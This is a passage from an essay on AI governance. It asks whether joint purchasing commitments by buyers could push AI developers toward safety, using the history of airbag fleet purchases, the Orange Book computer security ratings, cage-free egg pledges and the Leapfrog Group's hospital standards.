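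The Californian and Energy Star rules were about energy and the environment, not safety. They are good evidence that buyers can spread a cheap practice that also benefits the customer, but weaker evidence that buyers can make an AI company accept a costly delay for the benefit of people who aren't its customers.

### Committing together

A single AI buyer usually has much less influence than the federal government had over computers. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $30 million a year, and each of its large customers brings it $1 million a year in profit. The developer would let one customer leave in protest rather than adopt the precaution, and that customer would have spent, say, $100,000 on switching without changing the developer's decision. But if 35 such customers were ready to leave together, adopting the precaution would save the developer $5 million a year.

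Nobody wants to be the first of the 35, but a conditional pledge solves this. Each customer can sign a pledge that takes effect only when 35 have signed, and lapses if that hasn't happened within a year. Early signers lose nothing if too few others join. If the developer gives in before the pledge takes effect, nobody has to pay to switch.

Some customers will still prefer to let others apply the pressure, since they benefit from a safer developer either way. A conditional promise removes the fear of acting alone but not this temptation. Organisers can weaken that temptation by setting a threshold that requires all of the largest customers to join, because each then knows that the plan fails if it refuses. The risk is that one of them refuses anyway.

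Buyers must also consider competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Felstead writes about agreements between AI developers, but the section also applies to buyers. A joint refusal to buy from a company is a kind of boycott, and in *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) the Supreme Court limited the automatic rule against boycotts to agreements between direct competitors.

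Courts would therefore probably apply the rule of reason to a hospital, a bank and a city that adopted the same criterion. Five rival banks would run a greater antitrust risk, especially if they also discussed prices. Neither group could defend itself just by arguing that safer AI is good for humanity, because the test is about competition.

The condition that makes a joint pledge effective may also make it legally riskier. A buyer that publishes its own criterion acts alone, whereas 35 buyers whose promises depend on one another look much more like parties to an agreement. Felstead draws a similar distinction in discussing OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that is close to building human-level AI. A promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's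 consent, and so an agreement.

American buyers have had less official guidance on such questions since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A group that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review its plan beforehand.

### Are cage-free eggs a model for AI?

Some people who want to pressure AI companies model their approach on animal-welfare campaigns. By one funder's count, campaigners won about 3,000 new policies from food companies over roughly a decade. Many were promises to stop using eggs from caged hens. Nearly 1,000 companies had kept such promises, or 88% of those whose deadlines had passed.

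A cage-free pledge is a purchasing commitment in which a restaurant chain promises to buy eggs only from farms that don't use cages. The closest equivalent for AI would be a campaign to make banks, retailers and hospitals promise to buy only from developers that meet a criterion. But in an online discussion of the idea, an advocate of such campaigns wanted to target the developers themselves.

A former animal-welfare campaigner replied that this might not work. In their experience, a company gave in when fighting the campaign would cost more than meeting its demands. Cage-free eggs add a modest, predictable percentage to the price of one ingredient. An AI company that falls behind its rivals could lose far more, and nobody can predict how much. The advocate answered that a race also makes the company more vulnerable, since even a small disruption could make it lose its lead. The campaigner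 accepted this and became less sure of the objection.

The objection has less force against a campaign aimed at AI's customers, who may lose nothing if the leading supplier qualifies. The campaigner's other worry, which applies to both kinds of campaign, was that campaigners on AI did not yet have specific standards to ask for. Food companies had happily promised to "strive" for animal welfare but resisted specific standards. Animal groups had faced a similar problem when they wanted farms to use healthier breeds of chicken before anyone knew which breeds were best. They asked companies to promise to use whichever breeds a named certifier approved after finishing its research. AI buyers could likewise commit now to a standard that a trusted body will publish later, provided they can withdraw if the standard turns out to be useless.

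The record on eggs is little help in judging whether it is too early to commit to a rule for AI. A cage is easy to recognise, and a definition of "cage-free" written ten years ago still works today. Campaigners had to worry that companies would break their promises, but not that eggs would change so much that the promises stopped making sense.

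## Airbag cars for US government fleets, 1984 to 1990

In the early 1980s no American carmaker sold cars with airbags. General Motors (GM) had sold about 10,000 cars with them between 1974 and 1976 and then stopped. A 1977 federal rule would have required every new car to have either airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, scrapped it in October 1981. By then GM had decided that airbags would not sell at $1,100 a car, and Ford had cancelled its plan to offer them on large Lincolns. In *Safety Sells*, a history of the airbag, Albaum (2005) writes that the airbag industry was disappearing for lack of contracts.

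Raymond Peck, the NHTSA head who scrapped the rule, thought that airbags saved lives but objected to making them compulsory. He asked the big American carmakers to offer them voluntarily. GM and Chrysler showed little interest, but Ford was still paying for a mothballed pilot plant, and its director of safety engineering, Roger Maugh, worked out a plan with Peck. Under their plan, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal buying agency behind the AI contract clause of October 2026, would ask for bids on 5,000 compact cars with a driver's airbag. NHTSA and the GSA announced the plan in April 1983 without mentioning that Ford was already waiting to supply the cars.

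The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer*, credited Gerald Carmen, the head of GSA, who wanted to use federal purchases to "stimulate improved technology, safety and product quality" for everyone. The two accounts are compatible, since Peck had found a seller and Carmen had the authority to buy. But several people involved told Albaum that Nader took part in the negotiations and helped find other fleet buyers, so Nader's columns are better evidence of what the campaigners hoped for than of what the purchase achieved. Albaum, a former officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, was not neutral either.

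GM opposed the specification, according to Nader, and in the end only Ford bid. Ford had to test the system before delivery, and NHTSA checked the results against federal safety standards. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a review by Congress's audit office, put the extra cost at about $1,050 a car, or $5.25 million for all 5,000. NHTSA paid it. (Albaum has NHTSA paying $7,000 a car, which is probably the price of the whole vehicle.)

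Ford supplied the cars, which were 1985 Tempos. At a delivery ceremony in February 1985, the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, said she hoped the purchase would encourage carmakers to sell airbags to anyone who wanted one, and private companies to buy them for their own fleets (*Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, 1985). Nader reported in *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags* that the insurer Travelers ordered 600 Tempos, that three other insurers, USAA, State Farm and Allstate, also bought them, and that GM complained to Travelers. Insurers were unusual buyers because they may later pay for fewer injuries if they help make airbags common. Allstate had also bought 600 of GM's airbag cars in the 1970s, according to Nader's *New Airbag Developed, at Lower Cost, for Crash Protection*. Ford had hoped that private fleets would raise its total to 35,000 cars, but in 1986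 it could still make only 12,000 driver airbags.

The Defense Department took 300 of the 1985 cars. In 1987 GSA bought another 1,500 for $12 million, which brought its own total to 6,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*.

### What the crashes showed

By 31 March 1989, the federal Tempos had covered about 250 million miles, and 539 state police cars that NHTSA had paid to refit with airbags had covered 65 million. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 167 crashes in which an airbag inflated. Fourteen drivers had moderate to serious injuries, and none had worse injuries.

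The airbag did not inflate in another 793 crashes. In all but one, nobody had more than minor injuries. In that one, a Tempo collided with a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles per hour. The impact destroyed the car's electrical system before the sensors could set off the airbag, and the driver died. NHTSA judged that no equipment could have made the crash survivable.

These numbers are encouraging, but they don't show that airbags prevented injuries. Nobody followed a matching group of Tempos without airbags, so we don't know how many of the same drivers would have had only bruises without one. An airbag inflated when a frontal crash changed the car's speed by more than about 10 miles per hour, and the most severe of the 167 crashes changed it by only about 25.

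Roberts's figures allow a crude comparison between the drivers in these crashes, who had airbags, and the front passengers, who did not. Of the 31 passengers whose injuries NHTSA recorded, 2 (6%) had moderate or serious ones, compared with 14 of 162 drivers (9%). This doesn't show that the airbags were useless, because 31 people are far too few to judge by and only the drivers sat behind a steering wheel. But anyone who saw only the drivers' good results might have credited the airbag with outcomes that people without one had too.

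Deaths are even harder to learn from. NHTSA later estimated from national records that an airbag alone cuts a driver's risk of death by 14%. If a fleet without airbags would have N deaths, chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about √N. A 14% reduction stands out clearly only if it is at least twice that size:

0.14 × N > 2√N, so N > 204

A fleet would therefore need to be large enough for about 200 expected deaths without airbags. The government's fleets had one death. Before the cars were delivered, GAO warned that the project would not produce statistically significant evidence about injuries or deaths. Two NHTSA engineers, Backaitis and Roberts, called their own data "limited" in *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars* (1987).

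GAO did expect information about whether carmakers could produce airbags, whether the devices were reliable and whether drivers would accept them. The fleets were a good test of reliability. Critics had feared that airbags would go off without warning or fail when needed. In 315 million miles, two went off without a crash, both in parked, empty cars, and engineers changed the designs. NHTSA knew of no case in which an airbag failed to inflate as designed. Daily use also exposed faults while few cars had airbags. For example, Ford's *Owner Notification Program B61* (1985) told dealers that wiring to a crash sensor could corrode in some of the GSA cars.

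But the fleets could not reveal the worst danger, which was to children, because only the driver had an airbag and the drivers were adults at work. When carmakers added passenger airbags in the 1990s, some inflated with enough force to kill children in low-speed crashes. By January 2004 airbags had killed 41 children and 92 adults, while saving nearly 14,000 people by NHTSA's estimate. Ford had worried about children since at least 1981, but driving by federal employees could not have measured the danger to them. A company that tries out an AI model on its own staff faces the same limit if the people most at risk are not on its staff.

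### From the Tempo to Chrysler

Ford began offering the airbag to the public on the 1986 Tempo and its sister car, the Mercury Topaz, for $830. Maugh admitted that the price was unattractive. Dealers had to order the cars specially, and by May 1987 they had sold only 1,453, about a fifth of the number the federal government had bought. Ford then temporarily cut the price to $295.

A year later Chrysler's chief executive, Lee Iacocca, announced that airbags would become standard equipment. He had opposed them since running Ford in the 1970s. Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988) lists six Chrysler lines that now had a driver airbag. No American carmaker had done this before. Ford announced its own standard airbags the next month, and in the 1990 model year more than 2.3 million new cars, or 27%, had a driver airbag.

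The effect of GSA's order on Ford and then Chrysler is hard to separate from that of a new safety rule, which the government issued in July 1984, three months after Ford agreed to supply the Tempos. The Supreme Court had found in 1983 that NHTSA lacked good reasons for scrapping the old rule. Under the new one, a carmaker had to put automatic protection in 10% of its 1987 models, 25% of its 1988 models, 40% of its 1989 models and every car after that. The requirement would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed strict enough seat belt laws by April 1989, but they didn't.

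Carmakers could meet the rule without airbags, and at first they overwhelmingly chose self-fastening belts, which were cheaper. To encourage airbags, the government let a car that protected the driver by some means other than a belt count as one and a half cars towards the quota. In March 1987 it also agreed that, until September 1993, a car with an airbag for the driver and an ordinary belt for the front passenger would comply in full.

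Ford had asked for that concession. One of its executives told the Senate that, if the government granted it, Ford would make closer to a million driver airbags a year than half a million. GM promised half a million by the 1990 model year on the same condition. These statements link mass production to the regulation much more directly than any evidence links it to the government's 5,000 Tempos.

Americans could also see airbags work outside GSA's fleet. Mercedes-Benz had announced in January 1983 that it would sell cars with airbags in the United States. In late 1985 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body backed by insurers, expected Americans to buy at least 100,000 cars with driver airbags in 1986, about 85,000 of them Mercedes.

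Economists have offered a third explanation. Mannering and Winston (1995) found that carmakers supplied airbags because consumers became more willing to pay for them as word of real crashes spread. Airbags also spread in Europe in the 1990s without any regulation, which fits this view. Albaum objects that the argument leaves out how airbags survived the years when hardly anyone would pay for them, and thinks they would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s without government support. Yet even Albaum calls the 1984 rule the most influential decision in the airbag's history. Digges (2024), in *Summary of influences that led to introduction of frontal airbags*, the recollections of a former NHTSA executive, credits economic incentives, public demand and Chrysler's advertising with preparing the way for the 1991 law that made airbags compulsory. The paper's summary of causes does not include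 the GSA order.

The purchase probably mattered most inside Ford between 1983 and 1986. It gave engineers who wanted to revive the airbag a paying customer, and led them to fit airbags to a cheap compact car. Ford took the order before the new rule existed, so the rule can't have directly caused the sale, though after the Supreme Court's decision Ford could see that a rule might be coming. Regulation and consumers did much more than the purchase to increase the number of airbags from thousands to millions.

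### A feature, not a supplier

GSA ordered a fixed number of cars, equal to about 6% of its fleet of 84,000, with one tested feature, the airbag. It remained free to buy its other cars from anyone, including carmakers that refused to sell airbags. The contract needed no review clause because it ended when Ford had delivered the cars. GSA went on to order more, but if the airbags had worked badly, it could have stopped buying them, and NHTSA would have lost about $5 million. The contract was also easy to enforce because an inspector can see whether a car has an airbag.

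A promise to buy only from carmakers that put safety first might have prevented the purchase. In 1981 Ford joined the other American carmakers in urging NHTSA to scrap the automatic protection rule. A buyer who judged companies by their conduct could reasonably have excluded Ford, the only company that bid to build the cars.

GSA also succeeded with a small order. Americans bought about 10 million new cars a year in the mid-1980s, so 5,000 Tempos were 0.05% of the market, but they were nearly all of the demand for American cars with airbags. A buyer with little influence over a supplier's whole business can still be the main customer for a feature that few others have ordered. In AI, a group of hospitals might pay a developer to let an outside laboratory test a model before delivery, while remaining free to buy from the developer's competitors.

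The timetable would be harder to copy for AI. GSA announced its plan in 1983 and received the cars about two years later, which was reasonable for a device that GM had first sold a decade earlier. An AI model specified two years ahead would be obsolete on delivery, although a requirement for outside testing might not be. GSA also had an employer's reason to want airbags, because they protected the government's own staff. Its order is therefore evidence about buying safer products, not about choosing companies by their conduct.

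Relying on a single bidder is risky, and GSA had faced that risk before. In early 1968 it asked for 3,177 sedans and received one bid, from American Motors, instead of the usual three or four. In a trade magazine column, *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*, Walberg (1968) blamed new federal safety requirements for making cars more expensive while the government refused to pay more. A GSA official blamed the price limit. By law the government could pay no more than $1,500 for a sedan, a limit that hadn't changed in ten years, while carmakers charged dealers more than $1,900 for similar cars.

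The official's explanation is more convincing, because the safety requirements applied to all cars sold, and dealers were still buying them. Safety equipment may have widened the gap between cost and price, but the limit stopped GSA from paying more to close it. In 1984 NHTSA covered the extra $1,050 a car, and Ford's bid was enough. AI buyers who ask for an expensive precaution without offering to pay for it are more likely to repeat the experience of 1968.

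## Computer security ratings and the US rule "C2 by '92"

In August 1983, four months after the US government announced its plan to buy cars with airbags, the Defense Department published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* for rating the security of commercial computer systems. People called it the Orange Book because of the color of its cover. The department hoped that manufacturers would build more secure computers to earn better ratings, and that officials would ask for those ratings when they bought equipment.

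The armed forces had wanted safer computers since about 1970, when they were moving to machines that many people used at once. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, ran mostly unclassified cargo and passenger flights but occasionally had to keep a mission secret. It wanted to handle both on one computer, although some users had no security clearance. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) recounts that the government paid to develop secure systems for much of the 1970s. Late in the decade, the Defense Department decided instead to evaluate the security of commercial products, and in 1981 it set up a centre for this at the National Security Agency (NSA).

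### What the ratings required

The edition that the Department of Defense (1985) adopted as its official standard has seven classes, which from weakest to strongest are D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. D is for systems that fail to qualify for a higher class. Each class above C1 includes the requirements of the one below it.

A C2 system makes all users log in under their own names and keeps a protected record of what they do. It can grant or refuse a single person access to a file. It also has to clear storage before reusing it, so that users who create new files can't read what is left of someone else's old ones.

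C2 lets users share their files with anyone they like. B1 adds labels, such as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, that can override users' choices. Users may read a file only if their own level is at least as high as the file's, and may write to a file only if its level is at least as high as theirs. The second rule is meant to stop leaks, though it also stops a general working at Top Secret from editing a low-level memo. If the general unknowingly runs a hostile program, the program can read Top Secret files but can't copy them into a file that a spy with a lower clearance could open. Security engineers call this use of labels mandatory access control.

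B2 and B3 require developers to structure the system so that it resists break-ins, and to look for hidden channels, such as one program signalling to another by filling and freeing disk space. A1 requires the same features as B3, but stronger evidence that they work. The developer has to write a mathematical model of the security rules and a formal specification of the design, then use formal verification to check the specification against the model.

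Some of the people drafting the criteria wanted a menu from which each buyer could pick requirements. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, pointed out that purchasing officers know how to specify a purchase but not how to compare technical designs. A single ladder would give them a rating to copy into a contract. This settled the argument, as Schaefer, the centre's chief scientist, who helped write the criteria, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*

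The authors expected manufacturers to get their existing products rated C2 quickly, then earn higher ratings as buyers demanded more. They nicknamed B1 "training wheels" because they saw it as practice for the serious work at B2 and above. They also assumed that ordinary companies would want mandatory controls as much as the armed forces did.

### How an evaluation worked

Manufacturers paid no fee for an evaluation. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) describes five phases. A manufacturer first sent the centre a proposal setting out its goals and technical approach. During development, the centre's staff followed the work and commented on it, usually until six to eight months before release. They then studied the design in depth and wrote an initial report. In the fourth phase, they tested the product and tried to break into it, and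 added it to a public list of evaluated products if it passed. The last phase, for C2 and B1 products only, let the manufacturer release new versions without starting the evaluation again.

The tests at the lower levels were modest. For a C1 or C2 product, at least two evaluators with computer science degrees had to devise at least five attempts to get round the controls and spend at least 20 hours at the machine. A1 required at least 25 attempts, and at least 50 hours from each evaluator.

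Manufacturers most needed advice during development, but the centre's staff avoided giving any, partly because they worried that a government suggestion might legally count as an instruction to a contractor. A manufacturer could therefore make a fundamental design decision without knowing whether the evaluators would accept it.

Much of the later trouble came from the wording. C2 required controls over access to "named objects", and the Orange Book gave files and programs as examples, but it was unclear whether the channels through which programs exchange messages also counted. The evaluators, most of whom hadn't written the criteria, argued over such points with manufacturers in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The people who had written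 the criteria couldn't settle the disputes either. According to Schaefer, they often disagreed about what they had meant, and they had never asked experienced purchasing officers to review the wording.

The centre treated each decision about wording as a precedent. A decision could take from weeks to years, and it nearly always added a requirement. Staff called this "criteria creep". A manufacturer that had designed its product around the published text could then face additional requirements.

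Evaluators also wanted detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little at those levels. They argued that they couldn't understand a system without them. Manufacturers often had incomplete or outdated records, so they hired people to write new documents. Lipner says these satisfied the evaluators but did nothing to guide the engineers.

IBM sold RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files on its mainframes. The first public draft of the criteria had named RACF as an example of a C2 product, but later drafts left out the examples. In 1984 the evaluators surprised IBM by giving RACF a C1, the only one they ever awarded.

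Lipner attributes the low rating to reused storage. IBM's engineers thought that clearing it would slow the computer too much, so a new file on a system with RACF might contain old data. Schaefer, who presented the certificate to IBM, remembers that the rating was low because customers could turn off the record of users' actions to make the system faster. In both accounts, IBM put speed ahead of a C2 requirement. A rival product, ACF2, cleared reused storage and earned a C2 at about the same time. IBM had reason to feel misled by the draft, but buyers could learn of a real difference between the two products from the rating.

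### Why the high ratings found few buyers

By 1990 the centre had completed 12 evaluations at C2 and four at B1. Only two general-purpose systems, Honeywell's Multics (B2) and SCOMP (A1), had reached B2 or above. IBM had built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, but gave it to a small security company instead of continuing to market it. Digital Equipment's high-security system was the last attempt by a major manufacturer to get a high rating, and the company cancelled it in 1990 because too few customers wanted it.

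Companies had little use for the labels B1 required, and even less for the features required at higher ratings. A bank does not give its staff Secret and Top Secret clearances, and it is often more worried about someone improperly changing an account than about someone reading it. The Orange Book's ratings did not count controls designed to prevent improper changes.

The labels caused problems even for the armed forces. A military email system based on these rules was almost unusable when the Naval Research Laboratory tried it out. In practice, designers had to use the exemptions allowed for trusted programs, and each one weakened the mathematical argument that the system was secure. The labels did work in simpler settings. By informal accounts, they were useful at a Pentagon computing centre where programmers with Secret clearance built models for analysts who ran them on Top Secret data.

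Government purchasing rules made matters worse. Schaefer describes how a purchasing officer blocked an Air Force request for a B2 system as anticompetitive because only Multics could meet it. A second manufacturer would have removed the objection, but companies had little reason to build B2 systems if agencies could not ask for them. Other agencies asked for more than they needed. Many specified A1 when B1 would have been enough, because nearly all users had clearance for nearly all the data. At least one demanded A2, a class that existed only in drafts. The centre's staff also had trouble persuading their own director and office chiefs to use products from the list.

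A public agency could have the same trouble the Air Force had if it sets a criterion for AI so strict that only one developer qualifies.

### The C2 deadline

The government had meanwhile settled for the much easier C2 level. NTISSC's *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), issued by a committee responsible for the security of government information systems, gave federal agencies and contractors five years from 15 July 1987 to provide C2 protection. It applied to computers that held classified or sensitive information and had users with different access rights. The deadline gave rise to the slogan "C2 by '92". Agencies could make exceptions if an upgrade was too expensive, technically unsound or likely to disrupt their work, but had to justify each one in writing.

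The policy required agencies to have C2 security features in place by 1992, but not to buy products with a C2 rating. The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISs)* (1988) set the same requirement for the department's own offices. The Department of the Navy's *Controlled Access Protection* interpreted this as a requirement for functions, so a computer that had them could comply even if no one had evaluated it. The policy therefore put less pressure on manufacturers than the slogan "C2 by '92" suggests.

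Lipner's figures show how many evaluations the centre completed:

| Year | C2 | B1 | B2 or above | All evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1990 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 20 (including RACF's C1) |
| 1991 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1992 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1993 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 1994 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| 1995 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 1996 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1997 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 1998 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Lipner reads the rise from 4 evaluations in 1991 to 17 in 1994 as a sign that the policy worked. It may have, but the centre finished only two C2 evaluations in 1992, the deadline year, and the surge came two years later. Slow evaluations could explain the delay, since a manufacturer that responded to the policy in 1989 or 1990 might have waited years for its rating. The figures also overstate the number of new products because the centre evaluated several versions of some products. Most of the work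 at B2 and above in the 1990s was on new versions of SCOMP and Xenix, and nobody started a new system aimed at those classes.

Officials could comply with this policy much more easily than with the earlier push for high security, because they did not need to understand the criteria or remember the rule. Most manufacturers submitted the standard operating system they sold to everybody, so before long a government customer could hardly buy one that had not been through a C2 evaluation. Energy Star computers spread in a similar way.

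### Did the ratings make computers safer?

The features that C2 required are now common. Faigin's *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013) gives the policy some of the credit for the stronger security of Windows NT, on which later versions of Windows are based. But the access-control products RACF and ACF2 were already on sale in 1982, before the Orange Book was published, so some customers were paying for such controls without any push from the government. Lipner considers it an open question whether manufacturers would have added the C2 features anyway.

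Evidence that the ratings kept attackers out is harder to find. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software. According to Lipner, who gives no figures, it became clear that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. This finding is mainly about products with low ratings, because hardly anyone used products with higher ones. C2 evaluators had to check that certain features existed and look for obvious flaws, so a product could pass with thousands of subtler mistakes. The Orange Book described systems as resistant to penetration only at B2 and above.

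By then the Orange Book was being phased out. The centre had evaluated only American products, so other countries had set up their own schemes, and manufacturers that sold abroad had to go through two evaluations. In 1999 an international standard called the Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. The National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) carried the C2 requirements into the new scheme.

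The Common Criteria had the same problems, including long design documents and disputes over interpretation. Its members eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit. In 2014 the American branch announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It replaced them with narrow tests of particular features.

Lipner concludes that "the negatives appear to outweigh the positives". He thinks that the Orange Book led researchers and manufacturers to pursue approaches that proved unproductive, and that the government was too small a market to change how companies built their products. But he credits the book with making manufacturers more aware of security and leading, after 20 years, to international cooperation on evaluations.

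Lipner had worked on the problem since 1970 and reviewed the criteria before publication. He was at Digital by 1985 and later co-wrote an article about the lessons of its cancelled system. At Microsoft he created a programme that built security into the company's development process, a rival approach to having outsiders inspect the result. He knows the manufacturers' side better than most people, but he isn't a neutral judge of the evaluators.

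Schaefer, who worked on the government's side, takes a kinder view of the criteria, calling their publication "an important step" and still defending the short scale of ratings. Schaefer puts more blame on the centre, whose slow, overcautious evaluations, in this account, drove manufacturers away. Faster evaluations would have made high-security systems cheaper to bring to market, which might have helped at the margin, but they would not have brought Digital more customers, because a bank with no use for secrecy labels would still not have bought such a system.

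A commenter on Faigin's article who took part between about 1982 and 1990 called the evaluations "essentially a failure" but the Orange Book a "tremendous success", because it spread knowledge about security from a small government circle to the companies that made most of the world's computers. Engineers then took that knowledge with them when they changed jobs. This is plausible and fits Lipner's point about awareness, though nobody has measured the effect. If the commenter is right, counting rated products misses much of the benefit.

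### Speed of change and a wrong theory

Some of these failures happened because computers were changing quickly. By the time a product received its rating, the manufacturer was often selling a version several updates newer. A few manufacturers abandoned evaluations because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited. If rating an AI model took a year, the rating would have the same problem.

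Networks did more damage to the rating scheme, because its criteria were written mainly for a single computer with many users. The National Research Council found in 1991 that no computer the centre had rated included network software in the evaluated version. Customers connected many of these computers to networks anyway. On some of them, installing the network software formally cancelled the rating and added code that nobody had checked. The centre published a separate guide to networks in 1987, but the guide's general rules for combining rated products were not very useful.

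Other failures would have happened even if computers had not changed. Banks had no more use for Top Secret labels in 1983 than in 1993. The Orange Book started from a military problem and assumed that everyone else shared it. Asking companies which controls they would pay for could have exposed this mistake, and waiting ten years for the technology to settle would have added little. People who want to delay an AI purchasing commitment until progress slows down should check whether they could resolve their doubts now in the same way.

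The vague wording and the unnecessary documents were faults in how the centre ran the scheme, not problems of speed or theory. Better drafting and a time limit on decisions would have reduced them at any stage of the technology.

The government had promised to keep the criteria up to date. The 1985 edition invited proposals for revision, and the 1988 directive required the NSA to review them at least once a year. But after August 1983 the centre's managers had stopped making changes based on their own experience, because they wanted the armed services to accept the text as an official standard and feared reopening old arguments. Schaefer calls having to defend criteria that the authors knew were flawed "a painful and bitter pill".

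Manufacturers' investment then made the criteria harder to replace. In 1991 the National Research Council saw good reasons to break up the fixed bundles of requirements, but it would not recommend anything that undermined the industry's existing investment in meeting them. It proposed keeping the C2 or B1 requirements and building on them. Computer makers had taken the Orange Book seriously, whereas many agencies had ignored GOSIP. It took another eight years for the Common Criteria to replace the Orange Book.

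## US employers, hospitals and electronic prescribing: the Leapfrog Group

In 1999, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, estimated that preventable errors in hospitals killed up to 98,000 Americans a year. It urged large buyers of health care to reward hospitals for safety.

Large American employers pay for much of their workers' medical care. In 2000 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, founded the Leapfrog Group to organise them as buyers. More than 60 purchasers belonged at the launch, according to the Leapfrog Group's *Defining Moments from Our First 15 Years*. By June 2003 there were over 140, providing health benefits to about 33 million people, roughly one American in nine. They and their employees spent more than $57 billion a year on care. The 2003 figures come from Senate testimony by the group's executive director, Suzanne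 Delbanco (2003), in *Patient Safety*.

### What the employers promised

Members agreed to compare hospitals, explain the comparisons to their employees, hold their health insurers to the same principles and reward the better hospitals. Each member had to reward hospitals in at least two of three ways, which Relias Media's *Group to make business case for patient safety* lists as patient volume, price and public recognition. But the table of principles in Managed Care's *Leapfrog Group Actions Will Be Felt Throughout the Health Care System* includes "helping consumers make informed decisions" as a way of increasing patient volume. A company could therefore meet the reward requirement by giving employees a list of good hospitals and praising those hospitals in public, without paying any hospital more.

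The employers preferred safer hospitals but did not promise to buy only from them. Such a promise would have been impractical, since in 2001 only about 2% of American hospitals required doctors to enter prescriptions on a computer, which was one of Leapfrog's three standards. The other two concerned specialist doctors in intensive care and experience with certain risky procedures.

In 2004 one large manufacturer tried to move patients by waiving hospital charges for members of two unions, one of engineers and one of machinists, and their families if they chose a hospital that met Leapfrog's standards. AHRQ's *Some patients choose safer hospitals when an insurer offers an incentive program*, a summary by a federal health agency, reports that engineers and their relatives who needed treatment other than surgery became nearly three times as likely to choose a qualifying hospital. The machinists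 did not respond to the offer, and neither union's members changed where they had surgery. Only 18% of the hospitals in the area qualified, and many surgeons could not operate in them.

Elsewhere, hospitals felt little pressure. *Leapfrog Patient-Safety Standards are a Stretch for Most Hospitals* (Devers and Liu, 2004) drew on visits to 12 communities in 2002 and 2003. Many hospitals there reported that local employers and insurers offered no strong incentives, especially financial ones, to meet the standards. The head of a large Californian doctors' group told Medical Economics that Leapfrog's members employed only 5% to 10% of the state's managed-care patients. A hospital that ignored Leapfrog risked a small part of its business, and only if those patients left.

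They had little reason to leave. In a 2002 poll of 1,013 adults that Delbanco cited in *Experiences in Gathering Hospital-Specific Information*, a quarter had seen hospital ratings but only 3% had used them to make a decision. Employers also dealt with most hospitals through insurers, and Arnold Milstein, one of Leapfrog's founders, said winning the insurers' support was his greatest challenge. More than 20 years later, the Leapfrog Group (2024) still advised purchasers to "encourage their employees to consider" hospitals that met its prescribing standard.

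### The evidence for order entry

The prescribing standard concerned computerised physician order entry, in which doctors type their orders into a computer instead of writing them on paper. The software can check each order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results. In 1994 Betsy Lehman, a health columnist at the *Boston Globe*, died at a famous cancer hospital after staff mistook a drug's four-day total for its daily dose. Software programmed with the highest safe daily dose can warn a doctor about such an order.

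Leapfrog relied mainly on one study from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which had written its own prescribing software. Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, counted serious medication errors that reached patients, first without the software and then with it. The rate fell by 55%, from 10.7 to about 4.8 errors for every 1,000 days that patients spent in hospital. The reduction was smaller for errors that injured someone than for errors that could have but didn't. Most of the few other studies available came from the same hospital.

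Delbanco told the Senate that there was "overwhelming scientific evidence" for all three standards. That overstated the evidence for order entry, because nobody knew whether an ordinary hospital using software it had bought would do as well. Delbanco also said the standards were chosen because buyers could easily see whether a hospital met them.

Managed Care reported in about May 2001 that the original standard would also require a hospital's software to catch at least half of common serious prescribing errors in a test that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a non-profit, was still developing. Leapfrog had committed itself to a test that did not yet exist, much like the campaigners for healthier chicken breeds. The test was not ready until 2008, and until then Leapfrog could ask hospitals whether they used order entry, but not how well it worked.

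### Few hospitals followed

Leapfrog wanted hospitals to meet the order-entry standard by the end of 2003. That June, Delbanco reported that 5% of the hospitals answering its survey had order entry and that another 22% had specific plans to install it by 2004. Most of those plans failed or took much longer. Only 7% of the 1,282 hospitals in the 2008 survey fully met the standard, according to Attias (2009).

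Moran and Scanlon (2013), in *Slow progress on meeting hospital safety standards*, tracked the hospitals that Leapfrog had targeted. According to the summary in Becker's Hospital Review, the share with order entry rose from 2.94% in 2002 to 8.13% in 2007, or from 25 to 69 of 849 hospitals. About 40% of the targeted hospitals did not answer the survey at the start, and the response rate barely changed. Devers and Liu had already found that hospitals in five communities that Leapfrog targeted were no further ahead than hospitals in seven communities it did not target.

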